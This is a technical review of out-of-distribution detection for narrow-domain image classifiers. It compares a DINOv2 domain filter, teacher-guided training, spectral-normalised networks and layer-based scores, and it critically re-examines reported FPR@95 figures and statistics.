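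- If rejected images rank above all others but keep their ReAct order among themselves, the threshold falls inside the rejected group. ReAct alone flagged 41% of known tiles when it caught 95% of the X-rays, so it should flag about 41 of the 100 rejected tiles, and FPR@95 is about 0.4%.

The paper doesn't state how it merged the stages, but the Colon results match the second method. On all eight foreign collections, the filtered ReAct error is between 1.0% and 1.3% of the unfiltered error, as expected if the filter rejects about 1% of known tiles.

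So the reported 0.4% doesn't describe the published algorithm, which rejects all 100 tiles. To reach 0.4%, the algorithm would have to accept some images that the filter had rejected but ReAct scored as familiar. Yang and colleagues write that a filter at the 99th percentile should have a false positive rate of at least 1%, although several of their results are lower. The half-point difference matters little in practice, but it would be more useful to know the shares of foreign images caught and known images rejected at the chosen threshold.

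The ranking matters much more when the filter misses over 5% of a foreign collection. If the filter catches 90%, the second stage has to find half of the remaining images to reach 95%, and it again raises false alarms of its own. This probably explains why filtered ReAct still has an average error of 22.8% on Yoga.

The filter works less well with Mahalanobis, although the filter doesn't depend on the score that follows it. On Colon, the error with the filter is 52% to 58% of the error without it on every collection. With DINOv2 as the trained classifier, the filter works well with Mahalanobis too, and on Butterfly it reduces the error from 36.7% to 0.7%.

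A merging rule that adds a fixed penalty to the score of every rejected image would explain both patterns. If scores range from 0 to 4, as squared distances between unit vectors do, a penalty of 1,000 would lift any rejected image above all accepted ones. Mahalanobis distances are much larger, averaging about 384 on the training images with DINOv2 and about 2,048 with ResNet-50, and they can be far higher for new images. The same penalty might therefore not lift rejected images above the rest. This is only a guess about the code, but if it is right, the 11.8% for Mahalanobis is an artefact of the merging and not evidence about the filter.

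Ranking the rejected images by their DINOv2 distance would avoid the problem. If the filter rejects at least 95% of a collection, FPR@95 would then equal that of the frozen features, which is 0.1% for X-rays against colon tissue.

### Changes in the detection of new classes

Adding the filter left the averages for withheld classes stable, but it caused large changes on single datasets. With the DINOv2 classifier and the nearest-neighbour score, the filter raised FPR@95 from 77.6% to 87.5% on Butterfly and from 69.7% to 82.6% on Cards. With ResNet-50 and the same score, it improved FPR@95 on Butterfly from 67.0% to 56.5%. With ResNet-50 and ReAct, it worsened FPR@95 on EuroSAT from 55.5% to 65.2% and improved it on Fashion from 82.0% to 71.0%.

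The filter rejects too few known images to explain the rise in FPR@95, which was 9.9 points on Butterfly and 12.9 on Cards. If the filter only moves rejected images to the top of the ranking, the old threshold still catches at least 95% of the withheld images, and the only new false alarms are known images that the filter rejected. FPR@95 can therefore rise by at most the share of known images rejected, which should be close to 1%. ReAct on the same DINOv2 classifier hardly changed on either dataset, which also suggests that the filter didn't reject an unusual number of known images.

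A more likely cause is tuning, which relied partly on Tiny ImageNet. The filter rejects nearly all Tiny ImageNet images, so almost any second-stage setting looks good on them. The chosen number of neighbours could then work poorly for new classes, or by luck work better. Butterfly should be especially sensitive to this number because it has about 37 images per species, even before any are set aside for testing, so an image's 50th neighbour always belongs to another species.

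If tuning is the cause, a simple remedy would be to withhold one or two known classes during development and tune the second stage on them, since that stage has to detect new classes. This would require training an extra classifier without the withheld classes.

### Outliers that stretch the threshold

On Rock, filtering reduced the nearest-neighbour error on foreign images only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Yang and colleagues blame outliers in the training set, such as a marble countertop. A ResNet-50 for Rock trains on about 1,250 images, so only about a dozen lie beyond the 99th percentile. If the set contains more outliers than that, the threshold falls within the range of the outliers' distances.

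The thresholds were about 0.47 for Colon, 1.08 for Food and 1.78 for Rock. They make most sense as squared distances between feature vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one, for which

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. On that reading, the filter accepts an image if the cosine with its 50th neighbour is at least 0.77 for Colon, 0.46 for Food and 0.11 for Rock. A cosine of zero means that two vectors are at right angles, so the Rock filter accepts images that have almost nothing in common with most of the training set.

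Lowering the percentile helps, as the table shows. It gives FPR@95 in per cent for foreign images with ResNet-50 and the nearest-neighbour score.

| Threshold | Rock | Average of the other ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.8 | 25.8 |
| 99.9th percentile | 60.1 | 7.7 |
| 99th percentile | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 98th percentile | 27.9 | 2.2 |

The 98th percentile looks better in both columns, but by design it rejects twice as many known images, 200 in 10,000 instead of 100. These results don't fully show that drawback, because computing FPR@95 moves the threshold after the filter has run.

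The frozen features give a better estimate of how many known images a filter on Rock would reject. Used alone with the nearest-neighbour score, they had an FPR@95 of 6.6%, so a threshold that catches 95% of foreign images rejects 6.6% of known ones on average. The filter would therefore need to sit near the 93rd percentile. FPR@95 is 2.9% on Cards, 1.8% on Fashion and 1.7% on Yoga, so a filter at the 99th percentile will miss more than 5% of some foreign collections there too.

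Yang and colleagues advise developers in this position to check whether their dataset has a narrow domain. Photographs of countertops are easy to remove, but landscape photographs of rock formations are harder because they show the classes the developer wants to recognise and also resemble the scene photographs that the filter should reject.

### What five splits can show

To test whether the improvement is consistent, Yang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the five splits of each dataset. The test takes the difference in FPR@95 with and without the filter for each split, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. If the filter made no difference, each of the $2^5=32$ patterns of signs would be equally likely, so the chance of an improvement in all five splits would be

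$$p = \frac{1}{32} = 0.03125$$

The p-value reported for every dataset is the lowest possible with five pairs in a one-sided test. Such a test counts only improvements as evidence. The two-sided p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The p-value does not measure the size of the improvement. On Rock, the ResNet-50 error fell by 9 points and remained above 50%, while on Food it fell from 62.7% to 2.3%, yet both have the same p-value. The test also does not support the paper's conclusion that filtering never harms the detection of foreign images. If the filter did harm in 20% of splits, five splits without harm would still occur 33% of the time. The agreement among 11 datasets is more convincing than any single test, even though they all share the same foreign images.

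The tests compare only the nearest-neighbour score with and without the filter, and only on foreign images. They don't cover withheld classes, where the results for Butterfly and Cards got worse.

### Has DINOv2 seen the foreign images before?

A filter built on DINOv2 might do well partly because the model was trained on images like those in the test. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, describes the training set of 142 million images in detail. The developers started with established image collections, searched about 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and removed near-duplicates of the test images in their own benchmarks.

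Several Domain Bench collections overlap with this training data. It includes all of ImageNet-22k, so it probably contains the originals of most Tiny ImageNet pictures. The makers also used the textures dataset and Food-101 to find similar web images. One of the paper's two lists says they did the same with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The food pictures matched more than 21 million web images, and the makers kept one million of them. Neither list contains a medical or satellite dataset, handwritten digits or the house numbers, although the web images may include some of each.

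Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they added chest X-rays to the foreign collections. The near-perfect separation of X-rays from colon tissue is evidence against simple memorisation, but the two are easy to tell apart because only the tissue is in colour. Kidney tissue is a better test because those images are also greyscale. The frozen features had an average error of 0.0% on kidney tissue across all eight foreign collections, so they must have separated it from X-rays almost perfectly. A harder test would use two kinds of stained tissue, such as colon and breast.

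DINOv2's prior exposure to ordinary photographs is not a disadvantage for a hospital whose misrouted files are also ordinary photographs. It matters if the hospital expects the published results to hold for images unlike anything in DINOv2's training data.

Dependence on web images also creates a security risk. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that automated pipelines such as DINOv2's rely on unverified sources, which could let an attacker plant harmful training images. A filter built on the model would inherit any weakness those images caused, and a developer who only downloads the finished model has little way to find it.

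### The cost of a second network

The filter runs a second network, the small DINOv2 model, on every image. This model splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and processes them in 12 blocks, which takes roughly 6 billion multiplications. ResNet-50 takes about 0.3 billion for the 64-by-64-pixel images in Domain Bench, so the filter requires nearly 20 times as much computation as the classifier. If ResNet-50 also received 224-by-224-pixel images, the ratio would be about 1.5.

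The neighbour search adds little computation. A colon classifier has about 47,000 training images, and storing 384 numbers for each takes about 70 megabytes. Comparing a new image with all of them adds about 18 million multiplications, well under 1% of the number DINOv2 uses.

These requirements are small for a hospital server but could rule out the filter on a satellite or a field sensor. The developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier to use the filter, and can keep the same filter when replacing the classifier with another trained on the same images. In 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed teacher-guided training, which needs no second network after training. Their main results don't include the domain filter, so they don't show which method works better.

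### Other input checks

Some images from other domains can be detected without a neural network. For example, a rule that rejects grey images would keep chest X-rays away from the colon classifier. Yang and colleagues accept that simple methods might filter out obviously different domains, but they give the X-rays as an example of a nearby domain that requires more than simple methods. Comparing DINOv2 with a colour rule would have shown how much of the task needs DINOv2.

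A check can also be part of the classifier. Wollek et al. (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained a chest X-ray network with 15 outputs, one for each of 14 conditions and one for "no finding". Each output passes through its own sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to add up to one, so all 15 can be low for an X-ray of a knee, while a healthy chest should score high on "no finding".

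This adds almost no computation, but it depends on the classifier's own features. If training on chest images has made those features insensitive to the difference between a chest and a knee, the "no finding" output may be high for both. In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues object on similar grounds to any detector that relies on a classifier trained only on known classes. Their objection is a reason to use a separate check or to include images from other domains in the classifier's training.

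*Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019), a much earlier system, is a free tool that looks for diseases in chest X-rays and runs in a web browser. Anyone can give it any picture, so it routinely risks receiving images that aren't chest X-rays. Before making a diagnosis, Chester runs a separate check with an autoencoder, which compresses the image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained only on chest X-rays, about 106,000 of them, so it rebuilds other pictures badly, and Chester rejects any image whose reconstruction error is too high.

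Cohen and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the error, using bone X-rays, handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 photographs as foreign images. Distance in the compressed representation missed most of them. Three measures of the difference between the original and rebuilt images worked about equally well, and the photographs were the hardest to detect. The measures differed on chest X-rays of children from another hospital, which a measure of structural similarity could separate from the photographs but squared pixel error could not.

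An ordinary autoencoder with the structural measure was better at detecting foreign images overall, but the researchers chose an adversarially trained one because its errors also show the user which parts of the picture look unlike a chest X-ray. The check and the diagnosis together took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds for the calculation that explains a diagnosis.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the autoencoder on the children's X-rays, a kind of test that the domain filter hasn't had. These were chest X-rays, some with pneumonia, one of the tool's known conditions, so they were not OOD by the definition used for Domain Bench. The autoencoder still tended to mark them as outliers. To check whether this was a mistake, Cohen and colleagues ran the disease classifier on all of them. As they tightened the limit and kept fewer images, the classifier did better on the rest,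 so the autoencoder had tended to reject the images that the classifier handled badly.

The domain filter needs the same test on known tissue types from a second hospital, because many of that hospital's tiles might fall beyond the filter's threshold. If the classifier is much less accurate on the rejected tiles than on the accepted ones, the filter is preventing wrong diagnoses. If its accuracy is the same on both, the filter is discarding usable slides, and the developer should add images from the second hospital to the stored features and recalculate the threshold.

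## Keeping domain features during training

A domain filter leaves the classifier unchanged and runs DINOv2 alongside it on every image. Teacher-guided training (TGT), which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026, needs DINOv2 only during training. The classifier learns to predict the labels and part of the DINOv2 features, and then works without DINOv2 and with any post-hoc score. TGT improves the detection of images from outside the domain on most of the eight datasets, but by less than the paper's main table suggests. On most photographic datasets, it still detects them far less well than the filter.

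### How the teacher guides the classifier

The method has five steps:

1. Pass a training image $x$ through the frozen DINOv2 model, the teacher, to get its feature vector $u(x)$ of 384 numbers.
2. Compute the mean teacher feature $m_c$ of each class and the overall mean $m$, and collect the differences in a matrix $U=[m_1-m,\dots,m_C-m]$.
3. Remove the directions that separate the class means:

$$P = U(U^\top U+\epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top, \qquad u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P)\,(u(x)-m)$$

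4. Add a second output head $h$ to the classifier, and train it to predict $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the classifier's own feature vector $z$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{TGT}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\big(h(z),\,u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

5. After training, discard the teacher and the extra head.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the main experiments set the weight $\lambda_{\text{TGT}}$ to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ is needed because the weighted differences in $U$ add up to zero, so $U^\top U$ has no inverse.

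Suppose the teacher outputs only two numbers per image, and two tissue types have means $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, so the overall mean is zero. A tile of the first type has features $(3,4)$. Subtracting its component along the line joining the means, $(4,2)$, leaves a target of $(-1,2)$. A tile of the second type with features $(-5,0)$ has the component $(-4,-2)$ and leaves the same target, so the target doesn't distinguish the two types in this example. The loss compares only directions, so a prediction of $(-2,4)$ would have a loss of zero and a prediction of $(0,1)$ would have a loss of about 0.11.

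A withheld tissue type might differ from the known ones along $(-1,2)$. The projection keeps that direction, so TGT could also help detect new classes.

Suppose the teacher has a third output that equals 7 for every tissue tile and 0 for a digit. Subtracting the overall mean makes this output zero in every training target, so TGT doesn't train the classifier to encode features that all its training images share exactly. It rewards features that vary within the classes, such as the shade of the stain, and these may or may not respond to a foreign image. The same gap between training images and foreign images limited the theorem on domain feature collapse.

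The paper is unclear about where the class means come from. According to the main text, they are computed on the training set, but the appendix describes targets computed separately for each batch of 256 images. If the means also come from the batch, each of Food's 67 training classes has fewer than four images per batch on average. The projection would then remove some directions that reflect only which images happened to be in the batch.

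### What changes on eight datasets

The table gives the ResNet-50 results for each dataset before and after TGT, in per cent. The first three columns are FPR@95.

| Dataset | Foreign images, Mahalanobis | New classes, Mahalanobis | Foreign images, energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 12.7 → 0.7 | 40.6 → 26.4 | 70.7 → 25.8 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| EuroSAT | 13.7 → 1.8 | 51.4 → 43.5 | 50.1 → 10.3 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
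| Fashion | 6.3 → 2.7 | 75.5 → 64.4 | 15.8 → 53.7 | 98.4 → 98.3 |
| Tissue (kidney) | 3.7 → 0.9 | 91.3 → 93.5 | 79.2 → 61.5 | 78.9 → 79.0 |
| Food | 52.2 → 35.2 | 76.8 → 74.4 | 62.9 → 51.9 | 52.9 → 57.8 |
| Garbage | 14.5 → 17.9 | 57.5 → 53.2 | 35.0 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 92.4 |
| Rock | 46.5 → 33.9 | 83.5 → 83.9 | 70.6 → 61.3 | 66.5 → 74.2 |
| Yoga | 30.2 → 31.7 | 70.7 → 66.1 | 34.1 → 35.9 | 84.8 → 80.7 |
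| Average | 22.5 → 15.6 | 68.4 → 63.2 | 52.3 → 41.7 | 83.8 → 85.2 |

The averages in the last row don't match the paper's main results. In the main results, Mahalanobis's FPR@95 falls from 25.6% to 13.9% on foreign images and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes, gains of 11.7 and 11.0 points. The results for the individual datasets give gains of only 6.9 and 5.2 points. In both cases, FPR@95 starts higher and ends lower in the main results, so the discrepancy favours TGT.

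The nearest-neighbour results are more reliable. In the main table, the average on foreign images falls from 35.0% to 22.7%, which matches the individual dataset results, and all eight datasets improve. The paper's text contradicts the table, giving a final average of 20.06% and a gain of 12.87 points. The correct gain is 12.3 points. On new classes, the nearest-neighbour score barely improves, from 70.3% to 68.4%.

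With Mahalanobis, the average error rose on Garbage and Yoga, although Yang and colleagues write that distance scores benefit uniformly. The Garbage result probably comes from a single failed split. The error there averages 17.9% over the five splits with a standard deviation of 34 points, which is possible only if one split has a very high error and the others are close to zero.

On Fashion, the energy and softmax scores both got much worse although accuracy hardly changed. The softmax score went from 19.7% to 53.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the features over more directions can weaken a classifier's confidence where its class boundaries already worked well. Developers who adopt TGT should therefore recheck which score they use.

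### Does the repair work by restoring rank?

TGT raised the average effective rank from 60 to 84, and Yang and colleagues argue that detection improves in proportion to this gain. Their figure shows only five of the eight datasets. Across all eight, using the Mahalanobis results, the rank correlation between the rise in effective rank and the fall in FPR@95 is +0.64, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The correlation is −0.14 when the rise is measured as a proportion of the starting value.

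Yoga is the clearest exception. Its effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but detection of foreign images did not improve. Rock's features had hardly collapsed before the change, yet it gained about as many points as Colon.

Better classification may explain part of the improvement. The two datasets with the largest gains in accuracy, Rock and Food, also had the largest falls in Mahalanobis error, while both accuracy and detection got worse on Yoga. DINOv2 learned from a vast collection of photographs, so imitating it could give a small network better features for food and rocks. Comparing TGT with a network trained to predict the *full* DINOv2 features would show whether removing the class directions matters, but the paper compares it only with ordinary and contrastive training.

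Yang and colleagues tested other loss weights on EuroSAT. A weight of zero is the same as ordinary training. The table gives FPR@95 in per cent, first for foreign images and then for new classes.

| Loss weight | Mahalanobis | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 / 51.4 | 50.1 / 42.5 | 54.4 / 55.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 47.2 | 36.1 / 68.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 / 43.5 | 10.3 / 39.3 | 28.7 / 49.5 |
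| 1.5 | 1.8 / 42.8 | 23.1 / 34.8 | 14.8 / 36.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 / 48.7 | 19.8 / 38.1 | 14.6 / 49.7 |

Every weight improves detection of foreign images, so on this dataset the improvement doesn't depend on choosing a particular weight. But the best weight differs between scores, and a weight of 0.5 makes energy and ReAct worse at detecting new classes. The energy result on foreign images goes from 21.3% to 10.3% and then to 23.1%, which looks more like variation between training runs than a real optimum at a weight of 1.

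### Fine-tuning, freezing and a DINOv2 student

Because label training may discard useful features, starting from a network that already has them is not enough. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on labels greatly weakened its detection of foreign images, while its average Mahalanobis error on new classes fell only from 81.2% to 68.3%. Yang and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. On images from shifted distributions, full fine-tuning did up to 7% worse than training only a final linear layer, even when it was more accurate on familiar images.

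Adding TGT to the fine-tuning made little difference to the distance scores. With DINOv2 as both teacher and student, Mahalanobis improved from 22.3% to 21.5% on foreign images and nearest neighbour from 31.9% to 30.0%. The logit scores improved more, with energy falling from 47.7% to 38.9%.

Yang and colleagues think the student learned little because its features already resembled the teacher's, so the extra loss mainly reinforced existing structure. This fits badly with their own account of the failure, because the existing structure detected foreign images almost perfectly and reinforcing it should have kept the error near 1%. More likely, the student kept predicting the targets on training images while its response to foreign images changed, because the loss does not constrain that response. A higher loss weight might help, but different weights were tested only on a ResNet-50.

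Training only a linear layer on top of a frozen DINOv2 would preserve its domain features. The same features could then be used for both the domain filter and the class predictions, so no second network would be necessary. This arrangement might lower accuracy or worsen detection of new classes, and neither Rochester paper tests it.

### Contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training needs no teacher model, but its results in the two Rochester papers conflict. In 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that Mahalanobis had an FPR@95 on foreign images of 57.1% for Colon and 64.4% for kidney tissue. In 2026, they reported 4.1% and 0.02%, but the rate for Yoga rose from 34.2% to 75.1%.

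The nearest-neighbour results are nearly the same in both papers on most datasets, including Colon (21.8% and 22.0%) and Yoga (36.1% and 36.3%). The networks are therefore probably similar or identical, and the change more likely comes from how the group computed the Mahalanobis distance.

The nearest-neighbour score is thus the better basis for judging the method. On the eight datasets, contrastive training had an average error of 44.4% on foreign images, against 35.0% for ordinary training. On new classes it did better, with 64.7% against 70.3%. The contrastive network started from random weights and the ordinary one from ImageNet weights, so the higher error on foreign images may not be due to the contrastive loss itself. The results still show that the loss can't replace broad pretraining.

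### Networks that preserve distances

Another approach is to prevent the network from mapping very different images to similar features. DUQ, a method van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a penalty for this purpose. The best-known later version is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process. A related method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), keeps spectral normalisation but fits one Gaussian per class to the trained features.

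*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies SNGP to lung cancer slides, states the aim as a condition on the feature extractor $f$:

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The lower limit $L_1$ matters for domain features, because it prevents a large change in the image from leaving the features unchanged. The paper treats spectral normalisation as equivalent to this condition, but on its own it limits only stretching. The lower limit comes from shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes $x+g(x)$ and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, then

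$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\rVert$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, it allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 65,000. The condition also can't hold for every input. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers and the feature vector has 2,048, so any continuous function from images to features must give some different images the same features.

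SNGP performs well on the usual tests. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest methods that use a single network, with OOD detection as good as an ensemble's while using close to the compute of one network. The most relevant test for a narrow training set is in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026). The paper trains networks on images of either white blood cells or amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease, and then tests them on images from other datasets. SNGP spread its class probabilities more evenly on these images than did an ordinary network, which tended to be confident, or a network that averages predictions over random deletions of units.

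Spectral normalisation may not be the best way to preserve distances. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) compared it with a penalty that limits both how much distances can shrink and how much they can stretch. In the same model, the penalty gave better OOD detection.

A good result does not prove that preserving distances caused it, because spectral normalisation also restrains the weights in general. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. It draws 20,000 random pairs of images, keeps the closest quarter, and measures how well the features preserve the order of their distances. It then relates changes in this measure to changes in the quality of the uncertainty estimates, with weight decay as a comparison. Applying the same procedure to Domain Bench would show whether preserving distances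 protects domain features.

Even a network that perfectly preserved the distances between images would do little to help detect new classes. Differences in stain and position can make two tiles of the same tissue less alike than tiles of two different tissues, and the network would also preserve this variation, which hides unseen tissue types.

### Scores on earlier layers

A developer can also leave training unchanged and compute the score from layers where the domain information has not yet faded. In medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, a Mahalanobis score that combines many layers detected foreign images almost perfectly, while scores on the final layers failed.

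The same score does badly when the model is trained on varied photographs. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on foreign images was 73.9%, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary energy score. Its AUROC was 99.2% on digits but only 52.5% on textures. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and simple patterns. These vary little between tissue slides, so a foreign image stands out, but CIFAR-10 photographs contain so many patterns that a texture looks ordinary. The score may therefore work better with a narrow training set.

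Guglielmo and Masana also computed an energy from the outputs of every layer. Choosing the best layer for each kind of OOD image after seeing the results raised the AUROC to 96.0% on foreign images and from 87.6% to 90.3% on similar ones. Some of these layers gave OOD images lower energy than ID images, so they also had to choose the direction of the score. A developer can't make either choice without OOD examples. The three methods that combined all layers without such examples were worse than the ordinary energy score on both groups.

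Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found the same difficulty in large pretrained models, with ImageNet as the training set. Single earlier layers rarely beat the last one, though they were at a disadvantage because the researchers reused the final layer's output head, which was never trained on earlier features. Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, mainly for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. To choose the layers, the researchers scored unlabelled ID images with each candidate set and picked the set whose scores were most concentrated. In one CLIP model, this lowered the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 45.6% to 29.0%. DINOv2 benefited less reliably, and transformers trained on labels hardly benefited.

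Layer scores add almost no computation, but in the clinic they can reject known tissue types when the images come from an unfamiliar scanner, as the multi-layer Mahalanobis score did in the tumour tests.

### Learning the background

Ding and Pang (2023), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, train a classifier to recognize the background as a separate class. They first train an ordinary classifier, find the parts of each image that support its label, and label all other pixels "background". They then train a second network to assign every pixel to one of the $K$ known classes or the background class. Averaging over the image converts this network into a classifier with $K+1$ outputs. The extra output measures how familiar the background looks. The detector scales this output and adds it to an ordinary out-of-distribution score.

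With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the addition lowered the energy score's average error, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, from 24.0% to 7.6%. With CIFAR-100, the error fell from 53.8% to 33.7%, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The background output alone almost never missed a texture image. But when the training set was CIFAR-100 and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which has similar backgrounds, it missed 89.2% of them, compared with 64.3% for the energy score. This is a small example of the masking failure and shows why the method needs both scores.

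Ding and Pang didn't test a single-domain training set. The method assumes that the context occupies its own part of the picture, as it does in photos of food on a table or a person in a room. In a colon tile, tissue fills the whole image, and the stain that marks it as a slide colours both the cells and the space between them. The approach therefore seems most promising for photographic collections such as Food and Yoga, where errors remained high with TGT.

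Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the background in the opposite way. They treat background patches from the training images as imitation OOD inputs and train the network to respond to them weakly. They reason that OOD images often have the same kind of background as ID images, which is true for a new class inside the domain but not for a digit shown to a tissue classifier. On a single-domain dataset, this training could help detect new classes but weaken the network's response to the background context that a domain check needs.

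### Guided training or a filter?

The headline FPR@95 averages on foreign images can't be compared directly because they cover different datasets. The filter's 2.5% is an average over ten datasets that exclude Rock, its worst case, while TGT's 13.9% is an average over eight that include it. The next table averages each method's individual results over the same eight datasets, in per cent. All rows use a ResNet-50.

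| Training and score | Foreign images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 22.5 | 68.4 |
| TGT, Mahalanobis | 15.6 | 63.2 |
| TGT, ViM | 15.7 | 60.7 |
| TGT, nearest neighbour | 22.7 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary, filter and nearest neighbour | 9.0 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, filter and Mahalanobis | 17.4 | 69.1 |

The filter with nearest neighbour still does best on foreign images, but the gap is smaller and depends on the kind of dataset. On the four collections with a uniform imaging set-up, the filter has an average error of 0.9%, compared with 1.5% for TGT with Mahalanobis. On Food, Garbage and Yoga, the filter averages 5.3% and TGT 28.3%. TGT does better on Rock, with an error of 33.9% compared with 52.5% for the filter, although a stricter threshold lowers the filter's error to 27.9%.

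TGT does better on new classes because, by design, the filter hardly affects them. The improvement is largest on Colon, where TGT with Mahalanobis reaches 26.4% and the filtered detectors stay near 41%. On kidney tissue, neither method is much better than guessing. An average above 60% means both methods would raise far too many false alarms if set to catch most new classes.

The filter runs DINOv2 on every image the deployed model receives, while TGT adds no computation after training and so suits a satellite or a field sensor better. However, TGT requires a new training run, which the filter does not, and has to run the teacher on each randomly cropped image during that run. If the teacher receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, this could make training on small tiles take about seven times as much computation.

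A developer could also place the filter in front of a classifier trained with TGT. The filter would remove most photographs from outside the domain, and the classifier's richer features would help with new classes. This would again require running DINOv2, and the published comparisons don't show whether the two gains are additive.
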